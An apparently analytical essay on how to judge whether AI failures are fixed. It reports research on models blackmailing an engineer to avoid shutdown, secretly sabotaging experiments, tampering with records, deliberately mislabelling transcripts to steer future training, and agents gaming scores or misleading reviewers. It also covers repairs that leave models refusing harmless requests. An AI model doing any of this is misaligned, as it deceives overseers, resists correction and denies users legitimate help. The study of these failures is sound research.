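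For mistakes that users run into by accident, a fairly narrow set of paraphrases seems right, provided that they resemble what people actually type. Deliberate misuse requires a wider set, because the attacker chooses the wording and a safety claim that covers only close paraphrases provides little assurance. In both cases the developer should choose the set when the failure is reported. Once a repair exists, the developer may be tempted to include only the variants it happens to fix.

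### Why ten wordings are too few

Suppose a tester writes ten wordings of the dosage question, runs each 30 times and sees no failures. Because runs of the same wording are correlated, the upper bound on the failure rate is higher than the 1% that 300 independent runs would give.

How much higher depends on the within-wording correlation, ρ. It is 0 if every wording has the same failure probability, and 1 if each wording either always fails or never does. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the security company APIsec, applies a standard correction from survey research called the design effect. With m runs per wording, it is:

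design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would carry about the same information. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 19 independent runs. After 19 independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 14%.

Kaur warns that this is only a first approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model. It treats each wording's failure probability as a random draw from a beta distribution and directly calculates the chance of a test with no failures. The bounds below show both methods' results for such tests when ρ = 0.5.

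| Test | Total runs | Upper bound, design effect | Upper bound, beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 wordings, 30 runs each | 300 | 14% | 7.4% |
| 30 wordings, 10 runs each | 300 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 100 wordings, 3 runs each | 300 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 300 wordings, 1 run each | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 wordings, 1,000 runs each | 10,000 | 14% | 4.0% |

The two methods' bounds differ by a factor of two or more when there are few wordings, but both improve more from adding wordings than from adding runs. Running ten wordings 1,000 times each takes 33 times as many runs as running 300 wordings once each, and gives a worse bound by either method.

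A tester who sees no failures can't estimate ρ from that test, because it gives no information about how failures cluster. The best evidence is the old model's failures. If three of the ten wordings produced nearly all of them, ρ is high. The repair might have changed the pattern, so this is only a rough guide.

Writing 300 substantially different wordings is also hard. A model asked for 300 rewrites of one sentence will start to repeat itself, and the near-copies form clusters of their own. Using several generators and drawing on questions from real users both help.

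Testing too few wordings can also miss a failure altogether. If 5% of possible wordings always trigger the failure, a tester needs 59 randomly chosen wordings to have a 95% chance of including one of them, the same as the number of reruns needed for a prompt that fails 5% of the time. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) similarly found that models answered many factual questions correctly at first but got them wrong under at least one of several equivalent rewordings. Even larger models did this, though they made fewer mistakes on any single rewording. The paper's rewordings came from a generator meant to expose such errors, so ordinary rewordings would probably cause fewer. If the models sampled their answers, they would also have got some questions wrong when asked again in the original words.

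*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes scoring a model in three ways: how often it is right under every wording, how often it is right on average, and how often it is right under at least one. For judging a repair, the main choice is between the first two. An average can meet its threshold while one wording still fails often, as in the dosage example. Requiring every wording to pass would catch this, but that standard gets harder to meet as the tester adds wordings, which gives developers a reason to test fewer. It seems better to require a low average failure rate over many wordings and to publish the worst wording's result alongside it.

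### What more data cannot settle

Kaur distinguishes three conditions for generalizing from a test to real use. The test must be large enough, its prompts must resemble those people will send, and the model's good behaviour must carry over to prompts that ask the same thing in another form. More data automatically helps only with the first condition.

As with the rule of three, rarer failures require more data. A clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time, so it is good evidence for the safer model. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the clean run is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer model, which is almost no evidence. A larger test would solve this, unless the failure is so rare that the test would need an impractical number of runs.

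More runs don't help if the generator leaves out the variants that fail. If it writes only in English, a million clean English answers put no upper limit on the failure rate in Spanish. Kaur argues more generally that a clean result on one distribution of prompts puts no bound on the failure rate on another, unless there is reason to think the two are linked. Standard test prompts do seem unusual. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, using two measures of similarity. The test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. That comparison covers ordinary use, and Kaur says it does not show how far the test prompts are from real attacks.

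Kaur runs no new experiment on whether safety carries over to equivalent prompts, relying instead on attacks that other researchers have published. The argument is still sound, because on a test made of one sentence pattern, a model that has only learned to refuse that pattern can look the same as one that avoids the harm in any form. Kaur recommends publishing how consistently the model behaves across equivalent prompts and the gap between its results on known and new kinds of attack.

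Companies' reports rarely contain enough detail for this. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported worrying answers for four of 328 held-out prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt but did not publish how many of the 1,640 answers were worrying. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that sometimes fail, but not how often a user would see a failure. In nine public documents from AI companies, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials. None of the documents described how strongly failures were correlated across related prompts.

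### Rapid Response, 2024

In *Rapid Response* (November 2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested whether a developer who has seen only a few successful jailbreaks could quickly block others like them. They used six known attack strategies against GPT-4o and two smaller open models, and tested the repairs on both close and distant variants. Llama Guard 2 screened incoming requests for each model.

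For each strategy, Peng and colleagues had a language model write about 1,000 new prompts in the style of the examples, then used these to build five kinds of defence:

- Filter rules that match patterns in the text.
- A retrained version of the guard.
- A simple classifier that works on numerical summaries of prompts.
- The original guard, with the most similar known attacks shown to it as examples.
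- An extra instruction added to the end of each user's prompt.

Each defence was tested on new prompts that used the same strategies, and on prompts that used altered versions absent from training. The harmful requests in the training set and the two test sets did not overlap.

The retrained guard did best. After a single example of each strategy, it cut the attacks' success rate by an average of 99.6% on the same strategies and 93.6% on altered ones. At those averages, an attack that used to work half the time would now work 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% in an altered form. With a threshold of 1%, the failure counts as fixed if the neighbourhood includes only the same strategy, but not if it also includes the altered versions.

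The filter rules did nearly as well on the original strategies but fell much further behind on the altered ones, as one would expect of a method that matches text. Attacks got past the retrained guard about 12% of the time across both test sets when Peng and colleagues trained it without the generated prompts, and about 1.3% of the time when they used all of them. Training on a wide range of variants therefore extends the repair to more attacks, but the developer can no longer use those variants as the test.

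Peng and colleagues also tested how often each defended system refused harmless requests in ordinary WildChat conversations. They adjusted only the retrained guard to keep its refusal rate on its training data unchanged. Refusals on the WildChat test rose somewhat for all five defences, and least for the retrained guard. The researchers concede that the guard's smaller rise may be partly due to its training on other WildChat conversations. The conversations had also been filtered to remove inappropriate content, so few would have closely resembled an attack.

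Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the altered strategies were their own and that an attacker who knew how the defence worked could design harder ones. They add that fast repair suits failures that each do little harm, because the developer has time to respond before the damage builds up. It is a poor plan when a single answer can cause a disaster.

### Classifier safeguards since then

In January 2026, Anthropic researchers tested a much wider neighbourhood, the same aim by any route, which is the last row of the dosage table. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that block a conversation if it seems to be producing information about chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons. The researchers paid people to look for any way to extract detailed answers to eight dangerous questions, instead of writing variants.

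An attack counted as high-risk if it answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The previous system had 13 such attacks in 695,000 queries, and its replacement, which judged each answer together with the question, had two in 226,000. The replacement's rate was about half as high, but if both systems were equally strong, chance would still produce a difference at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. That calculation also treats every query as a separate trial. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the previous reply, has run only one trial, so the real number of trials is far smaller.

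The final version combines checks that need little compute with checks that need a lot. Over 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody got it to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. The paid participants had also failed to do this with an intermediate version, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found a way through that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Under the widest boundary, then, finding no failures mainly shows how long a particular group searched.

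*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a safety filter that a company retrained in rounds, one for each new threat. Each new version had to score at least 95 on the threat that had prompted it. On one kind of political misinformation, the score rose from 21.56 to 98.98. The filter also scored 92.36, 94.03 and 97.08 on three published attack methods that were not used in its training. These scores are better evidence of a real repair than those on the threats it was retrained for, but two of the three are below 95. Each round retrained the filter on all the data the company had kept, and its scores on early threats stayed high through the last version.

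### Testing the harmless neighbours

A model that refuses every question about medicines would pass any paraphrase test for wrong doses, but it would be useless to a parent asking what dose to give a sick child. The wider the range of prompts a fix has to cover, the more likely it is to block harmless requests too, and a test made only of prompts that originally failed can't detect this.

Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. That is a large improvement, but an average over all traffic is a poor measure of how the system affects people who ask about topics close to the blocked ones. If 0.25% of requests were harmless questions near those topics, such as chemistry homework, a safeguard could block one in five of them and still flag only 0.05% of traffic.

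To measure this, Canesse and colleagues generated ten harmless neighbours of each request alongside its 19 harmful variants. Five kept the structure of the request but replaced its purpose, and five reused its alarming words in an innocent question. For a request about how to steal a car, these might be "How do I wash a car?" and "How do police investigate stolen cars?" They tried four repair methods that push a model towards refusing by adjusting its internal signals as it writes, without retraining it. The results for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, show the trade-off most clearly.

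| Repair method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered | Change on a general knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 98.8% | |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8% | 94.8% | −10.2 points |
| AdaSteer | 87.6% | 86.7% | −4.0 points |
| AST | 87.1% | 28.4% | −17.2 points |
| CAST | 58.5% | 76.8% | −0.5 points |

AdaSteer and AST do equally well on the harmful prompts, but AST made the model refuse more than two-thirds of the harmless ones. A general exam is a poor substitute for testing on harmless neighbours. In CAST, the model's exam score barely moved, while the share of harmless neighbours that it answered fell by 22 points.

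The two kinds of harmless neighbour also reveal different mistakes. On Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer rarely caused refusals of innocent questions that contained alarming words, but often caused refusals of those with the same structure as a harmful question. Testing only questions with alarming words would have missed most of these refusals.

None of the four methods made any of the four models refuse more than 95.6% of the harmful prompts, so none would have met a 1% failure threshold, even on these mostly light rewordings. The true refusal rates may be slightly higher, because WildGuard, which scored the responses, missed 11 of the 78 refusals that people found in a sample. Differences of a few points between methods mean little, because the 20 harmful prompts in each neighbourhood are related. The models were small, and companies may have better repair methods, but none of these limitations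 explains a gap as large as the one between AdaSteer and AST.

A paraphrase fix should also not raise refusals of similar but harmless prompts by more than a stated amount. Suppose a model answers 98% of these prompts before the repair, and the developer promises to raise the refusal rate by at most two percentage points. If the repair has no side effects, the developer needs about 600 independent prompts on each version for an 80% chance of showing that the increase is within that limit. The developer must also keep these prompts out of the repair process. Otherwise, the developer could train the model to answer those 600 while it still refuses slightly different harmless questions.

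## Removing the behaviour or removing it from the test

A developer who trains a model on the questions that will later test it can pass the test without repairing much. A failure can disappear in the same way, so that none of the developer's tests find it any more, although whatever produced it is still there. Whether such a failure is fixed depends partly on how the developer got rid of it. For the wrong medicine doses, a developer could do any of these:

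- Put a filter after the model that checks each dose and withholds the wrong ones. The model writes as many wrong doses as before, but users don't see them.
- Train the model on cases like the test, meaning a large set of dosage questions with correct answers.
- Change what produces the failure. If the model gets doses wrong because it confuses pounds with kilograms, the developer could train it to handle units correctly in every kind of task.

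Each of these changes could bring the failure rate on dosage questions to zero. The results might differ on a question about the weight limit of a child's car seat, which the filter doesn't check and the dosage training didn't cover. Held-out variants of the dosage question are too close to the original to show any such difference.

### Teaching Claude Why

Developers seldom know the cause of a failure this precisely. In Anthropic's 2025 research on *agentic misalignment*, AI models from several companies acted as agents in fictional ethical dilemmas and sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic had to look for the cause, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company then tried to remove the behaviour from its Claude models.

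The researchers tested for unethical behaviour with three kinds of honeypot, which are made-up situations that give the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of runs on average, and the researchers tried several sets of extra training data to lower that rate.

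| Extra training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions in the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, with the AI behaving well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with better-reasoned answers | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations giving advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

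Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down bait very similar to that in the test, and were surprised that this helped so little. They then generated new answers with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to leave important decisions to people, and deleted the instructions before training. The AI behaved well in both sets of examples, but in the new ones it more often explained why the harmful action would be wrong, and they conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions.

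In the advice conversations, which looked quite different from the test, a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude what to do. Claude has no tools and takes no action. It answers in line with its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave. The quality of the answers mattered here too. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of runs instead of about 1%.

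The large set of similar scenarios and the small set of advice conversations look equally good when judged only on the honeypots. Anthropic also ran held-out automated audits, in which an AI model probes another for many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment in these audits. The model trained on advice had the best overall result for misaligned behaviour in an older version of the audit.

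This is fairly good evidence that two repairs can differ in ways a test result doesn't show, though it has limits. Kutasov and colleagues call the advice set the best of its type that they developed, so they may have chosen it partly for its honeypot score, which would make the 1% slightly optimistic. The audits cover a finite list of problems, and Anthropic was testing its own models.

### Looking for the cause

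Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, it might have spread from training in other skills, or the safety training might have had gaps. They now think the gaps were mostly responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools, so it offered little guidance to an agent with access to a company's email. Without that guidance, they think, the model fell back on patterns from its pretraining text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

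Several results fit this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one honeypot when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding tools to ordinary safety exercises, where the model didn't need them, also gave a small improvement.

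A rate of 19% is far from a fix, but the experiment is useful evidence about the cause. Training on blackmail scenarios could lower the blackmail rate just by teaching the model to spot that kind of scenario. Stories on other subjects can't work that way, so they must have changed something more general.

### A repaired test detects less

Kutasov and colleagues warn that narrow training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

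Suppose a model tends to harm people who stand in the way of its goal. If it does so in 22% of honeypot runs, a tester who does 20 runs has a 99% chance of seeing it at least once. After narrow training cuts the rate to 1%, the chance falls to 18%. If the model's behaviour elsewhere hasn't changed, the developer still has the problem and has lost the best way to notice it.

Anthropic released two models trained on honeypot scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the two Claude 4.6 models, which had not trained on those scenarios.

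Kutasov and colleagues consider narrow training sensible for a narrow problem, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak, where the test covers more or less the whole failure. They treat blackmail differently because they see it as one sign of a much broader fault. The distinction is reasonable, but a developer has to draw it before knowing the cause and has an interest in calling a problem narrow. Holding back some tests that look quite unlike the reported failure would help check that judgement. Kutasov and colleagues say that even Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the honeypots doesn't guarantee good behaviour in other situations.

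### New scenarios in summer 2026

In July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, went looking for such situations. Anthropic had by then reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The researchers wrote new scenarios, ran them on 14 models from six companies and kept revising them until some models failed. They describe four kinds of failure:

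- Secret sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to run an experiment that it had objected to, secretly changed the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did something similar once, and ten other models never did in 200 runs between them.
- Help with fraud. A company founder asked the agent to tidy a file that recorded a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.
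- Deliberate mislabelling. Claude models grading another model's behaviour often gave a label they had reason to know was wrong, when the right one would be used to train future models.
- Coaching a leak. Claude Opus 4.5, blocked from reporting a safety concern outside the company, gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a question, which she posted in a chat channel shared with researchers at other AI labs.

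None of this shows that the blackmail repair failed. The scenarios are different, and many of the models came from companies that had not used Anthropic's training. The rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers searched for failures and tuned the scenarios to particular models. Each model had 20 runs, so one that never failed could still have a failure rate of up to 14%.

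Whether Anthropic has fixed the failure in Claude depends on how broadly the failure is defined. Anthropic has largely fixed the blackmail in the original test. The broader problem of Claude acting against instructions in pursuit of its own aims is still open, because Anthropic says it applied the improved training to every model from Opus 4.5 onwards, and later models also produced the mislabelling.

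The mislabelling experiment also shows the effect of repairing a model's instructions. Each transcript showed an AI refusing its operator's request, for example to help with mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the instructions said that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models out of refusing in this way. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the instructions attached that consequence to the other label, its error rate was 16.7%. Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%.

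Lynch and colleagues then tightened the definition of "non-compliant" so that it clearly included any refusal, whatever the motive. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label in 92.2% of calls. Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7%, but in 75.6% of calls it gave no valid label, mostly because it declined to. Counting only wrong labels would show nearly the same improvement in both models, although only Opus 4.8 was now doing the task. Declining is still much better than giving a false label, because the people running the system can see that the model declined.

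Allowing the models to abstain lowered the number of wrong labels, but what the label would be used for still influenced the answer. With the original definition, Claude models gave the wrong label in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls, compared with at most 3.3% when the consequence was reversed. The comparison with other companies' models is weaker, because the researchers had chosen transcripts about subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

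### Repairs that depend on a cue

Sonnet 4.5 had trained on honeypots. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7% when Anthropic researchers suppressed its internal signals of recognising a test. This suggests that part of the fix depended on the scenario looking like a test. But interfering with a model's internal signals can have other effects, so its blackmail rate in a real office may not be 7%.

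Some repairs work only until a particular cue appears. In *emergent misalignment*, training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three remedies: mixing harmless examples into the bad ones, training the model afterwards on examples of good behaviour, and inoculation prompting, which means requesting the bad behaviour during training so that the model ties it to the request. The remedies lowered the overall rate of misbehaviour, but with all three, a model could look repaired in standard tests and still show the same broad misbehaviour when the prompt contained certain triggers. These triggers were hard to predict, so testers could not simply add them all to the test.

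The form of the test also matters. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) trained Gemma3-4B, a small model that handles text and images, on harmful examples. Its misalignment score was about 41 on a text-only test and about 71 on a test with images. Training on harmless examples and adjusting the model's internal signals reduced the bad behaviour substantially, but neither removed it. In both studies the researchers created the fault on purpose, so the results show that a repair can hide a failure, but not how often this happens with faults that arise by accident.

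### Ten failures and a team of automated researchers

If a repair can fit a test too closely, using several different tests should help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applies this approach to ten failures, including deception, flattery, invented claims and weakness to jailbreaks. Five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on one failure at a time. Each agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and tried again.

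For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 50% to 80% on a benchmark has closed 60% of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so a method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average is 60%.

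The agents saw the scores but not the test questions. The researchers also tested each failure in another form, using a benchmark they did not tell the agents about. For jailbreaks, it used a kind of attack that the agents' own benchmarks lacked. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model improvises a conversation to draw bad behaviour out of another. In conversations of one, three and five turns, the chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every failure. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

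The improvements varied greatly in size. Petri's judge scored the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10 (worst). The average score over three-turn conversations fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is reading. For deception it fell only from 7.5 to 5.7, which is too high to count as fixed by any sensible threshold. On both failures, methods from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well in these audits as the winner, so the last gains on the benchmarks led to little or no improvement in the audits. Chen and colleagues tested only four methods per failure here and treat this as an open question.

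Optimising for a single benchmark worked much worse. One team of agents saw scores only from Open Prompt Injection, a prompt injection benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. Three more teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks it hadn't used was close to zero. The agents had no test questions to copy, so repeated feedback from one score was enough to produce a fix that worked only on that test.

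Some methods simply made the model refuse more. On the HarmBench jailbreak benchmark, methods the researchers rejected for excessive refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, while those they accepted closed 28.6%. In the worst cases, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

In the main experiment, the researchers also tested whether training had reduced the model's general knowledge, school maths or ability to follow instructions. They disqualified a method if the trained model's 95% interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. This rule is lenient because a method passes unless the tests show clear damage, and the researchers estimated that a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are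 unlikely to be chance, even though some of the cases shared an original model. Some of these repairs probably made the model worse at following instructions.

### Resubmitting and hoping for luck

After the runs, the researchers had an AI monitor search all 1,601 of the agents' attempts for cheating, and they excluded 39 (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved methods. Some attempts did both.

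Resubmitting can raise a reported score because scores vary by chance. Suppose a method truly closes 20% of the gap, and scores vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of ten runs will average about 24.6%, with no change to the model. A team that reruns a reported prompt until it gets a batch with no failures benefits from chance in the same way.

Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was among the methods the study reported. Honest searching has a milder version of the problem, since the best of about 150 methods was probably partly lucky, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Fresh tests address both problems. The researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to report, then used Petri, which had played no part in the choice, as the final test.

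An early experiment on a much stronger model dropped that safeguard. With only about 2,400 training examples written by Claude Sonnet 5, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 reached a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the agent was trying to raise the Petri score, the result is weaker evidence about behaviour outside the audit.

### A filter that never fails

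Someone could object that if the bad behaviour is gone, it doesn't matter whether its cause remains. People are harmed by what a system does, and nobody can reliably look inside a language model to confirm that a cause has been removed. GlitchPatch, the table of swaps for faulty tokens, repaired most of them without changing the model. On this view, the claim that the cause remains is either a prediction about future behaviour, which further tests can check, or it is of no practical interest.

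The best case for this view is a hypothetical filter that withholds every wrong dose and lets every correct one through. The model still writes a wrong dose 40% of the time when it receives the reported prompt, but no user ever sees one, so the failure counts as fixed under the reported-prompt, threshold and paraphrase definitions. Anyone who denies that it is fixed has to explain why wrong answers that no user sees still matter.

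If a filter withholds a wrong dose, the parent still doesn't know what dose to give, while a retrained model might have given the right one. This objection doesn't apply to a request for help building a weapon, where withholding the answer is the whole aim. The filter also leaves the fault in the model, which the company might sell to a hospital without the filter. The confusion about units that produced the wrong doses might also spoil an engineering calculation that the filter doesn't check.

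These are all differences in behaviour, so the behavioural view still holds. The perfect filter has fixed wrong doses for the product that includes it, and the developer should claim no more than that. The example doesn't justify ignoring the cause in practice, because no test can show that a real filter is perfect. If the model writes a wrong dose in 40% of its answers to that prompt and the filter misses 1% of them, the user will see a wrong dose 0.4% of the time. Retraining the model to fail 4% of the time cuts this to 0.04%, provided the filter still catches the same share. A developer who knows the cause also knows where else to test.

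Filters have an advantage over retraining because they can stay in place when the company replaces the model, but they can be very crude. Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Meta after its chatbot falsely linked him to the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. According to Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck sues Meta, claiming AI chatbot defamed him*, Meta's side had told his lawyer that it had taken sufficient steps and considered the matter closed, while Starbuck alleged that the false claims continued. Fortune reported the lawsuit's claim that Meta had "fixed" the problem by wiping his name from the chatbot's written responses.

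Meta's filter may have removed true statements about Robby Starbuck along with the false ones. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised and said that the fix "didn't address the underlying problem". Starbuck and Meta later settled, as reported in Fox Business' *Robby Starbuck, Meta settle lawsuit over AI chatbot defamation claim*.

### Does a changed answer count as corrected data?

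The behavioural view may not satisfy data protection law, because the law covers the information a company holds and uses as well as what the company tells people. On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The answer also included true details, such as his home town and how many sons he has.

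The complaint relies on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which also applies in Norway. The article requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. noyb asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and "fine-tune" the model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine.

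By the time of the complaint, the reported prompt had probably stopped producing the story. noyb noted that OpenAI had released a new model with web search, which might make a repeat less likely. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reported that ChatGPT no longer gave the story and that noyb attributed this to web search. Search can supply better information without changing what the model would write on its own, so the story might come back in a product that doesn't use search.

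In an earlier case, which noyb brought in 2024 over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct such data, only block certain prompts, according to heise online. In the Holmen case, noyb argues that the false information may still exist in the training data even though the answer has changed, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*. By that argument, neither a block nor a search result corrects the error.

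A weak point in the argument is that noyb doesn't show that the murder story was ever in the training data. The model may have made it up from unrelated texts about crimes. In that case OpenAI has no false record to delete, and the problem is that the model tends to invent biographies of people it has little information about. Fine-tuning it on the facts about Holmen would be like training on the test. It would help him, which is the purpose of his complaint, but it wouldn't help other private people users ask about. Reducing the tendency to invent biographies would protect more people, though OpenAI could hardly promise Holmen that the model would never give a false answer about him.

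No regulator has yet ruled on this in his case. noyb wanted the Norwegian authority to decide it, arguing that OpenAI's Irish office had no real control over the model and existed to benefit from the Irish regulator's inaction. The Irish regulator became the lead authority anyway. noyb's case page lists the complaint as pending, and the latest entry is an update from that regulator on 30 June 2025.

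## How the definition changes the measured time-to-fix

The measured time-to-fix depends on when counting starts and what counts as a fix. ChatGPT had probably stopped producing the false murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen before noyb complained about it. If "fixed" means that the reported prompt no longer produces the story, the time-to-fix, counted from the complaint, was zero days. If it means that OpenAI has corrected its data, the failure has been open for more than 18 months.

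### What starts the clock

The clock could start on any of these dates:

- **First occurrence:** the day the model first produced the failure, often the day a faulty version went live.
- **First report:** the day someone first told the developer.
- **Confirmation:** the day the developer reproduced the failure.

Suppose a new version introduces a failure, a user reports it 20 days later, and the developer reproduces it the day after that. If the developer repairs it two days after the report, the fix took 22 days counted from the release, 2 from the report, or 1 from the reproduction. If the repair comes 60 days after the report, the fix took 80, 60 or 59 days. The choice of starting point therefore makes the largest proportional difference for quick fixes, which companies are most likely to advertise.

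Measuring from a failure's first occurrence best captures how long users were exposed, but often nobody knows that date. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 runs may have done so since the model's release. The confirmation date is easier to establish, but measuring from it favors developers who are slow to confirm failures. If a developer takes a month to reproduce an intermittent failure, the recorded time excludes that month, and if the developer never reproduces it, the failure isn't recorded at all.

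Starting the clock at the first report is a reasonable compromise, though people can disagree about which report was first. Google took about a year to remove the two liver summaries if the British Liver Trust told the company when it spotted the problem in early 2025, and at most eleven days if Google first heard from The Guardian. A fault shared by several companies' models has a different first report at each company. Longpre and colleagues found that companies rarely pass on the reports they receive, so if a researcher tells one company in March, another may not hear of the fault until June.

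### What stops it

The simplest rule ends the time-to-fix measurement on the date the developer ships a patch. A stricter rule ends it when the patched model passes a test, and an even stricter rule requires the model to keep passing for a set period.

A fault in Anthropic's Claude shows how far apart these dates can be. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts from 5 August 2025, which made the answers worse. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

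Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, and it had reached the company's own platform and Google's cloud service by 16 September and Amazon's by 18 September. Anthropic's status page for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), described this bug as resolved on 9 September. On 12 September the company said there that it had dealt with the causes of all the reported problems and was monitoring the results, and it closed the incident on 17 September.

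The time to fix was 44 days from the first misrouted request to the end of the rollout, and six days from 29 August, when complaints spiked, to the day Anthropic deployed the fix.

The five days of monitoring were a waiting period, although Anthropic gave no maximum failure rate. A waiting period is most useful if it is long enough to include a model update, because an update can undo an earlier fix. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or one every ten weeks on average. At that pace, a 90-day wait would usually include an update and a 14-day wait usually wouldn't.

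A company that uses a waiting period also has to decide which date to record. If a model first passes its test on day 60 and is still passing on day 150, the company could truthfully report either day.

### One failure under every definition

The effect is easier to see with one invented failure whose true rates are known. A user reports it on day 0, when the reported prompt fails 40% of the time and variants of it fail 20% of the time. The failure then goes through these stages:

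- On day 2, the developer adds a filter that stops the reported prompt from failing. The filter does nothing for the variants.
- On day 14, extra training cuts the failure rate over the variants to 3%.
- On day 60, a better repair cuts it to 0.2%.
- On day 100, the developer releases a new version of the model, and the rate over the variants rises to 2% and stays there. The filter still works on the reported prompt.

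| Definition of "fixed" | When the model meets it | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reported prompt passes 20 reruns | Day 2 | Still holds |
| Failure rate over variants has halved | Day 14 | Still holds |
| Rate below 5% | Day 14 | Still holds |
| Rate below 1% | Day 60 | Failure returns on day 100 |
| No failures in one test of 300 variants | Day 60, with probability 55% | A repeat after day 100 would almost certainly fail |
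| Rate below 1% for 30 days | Day 90 | Failure returns on day 100 |
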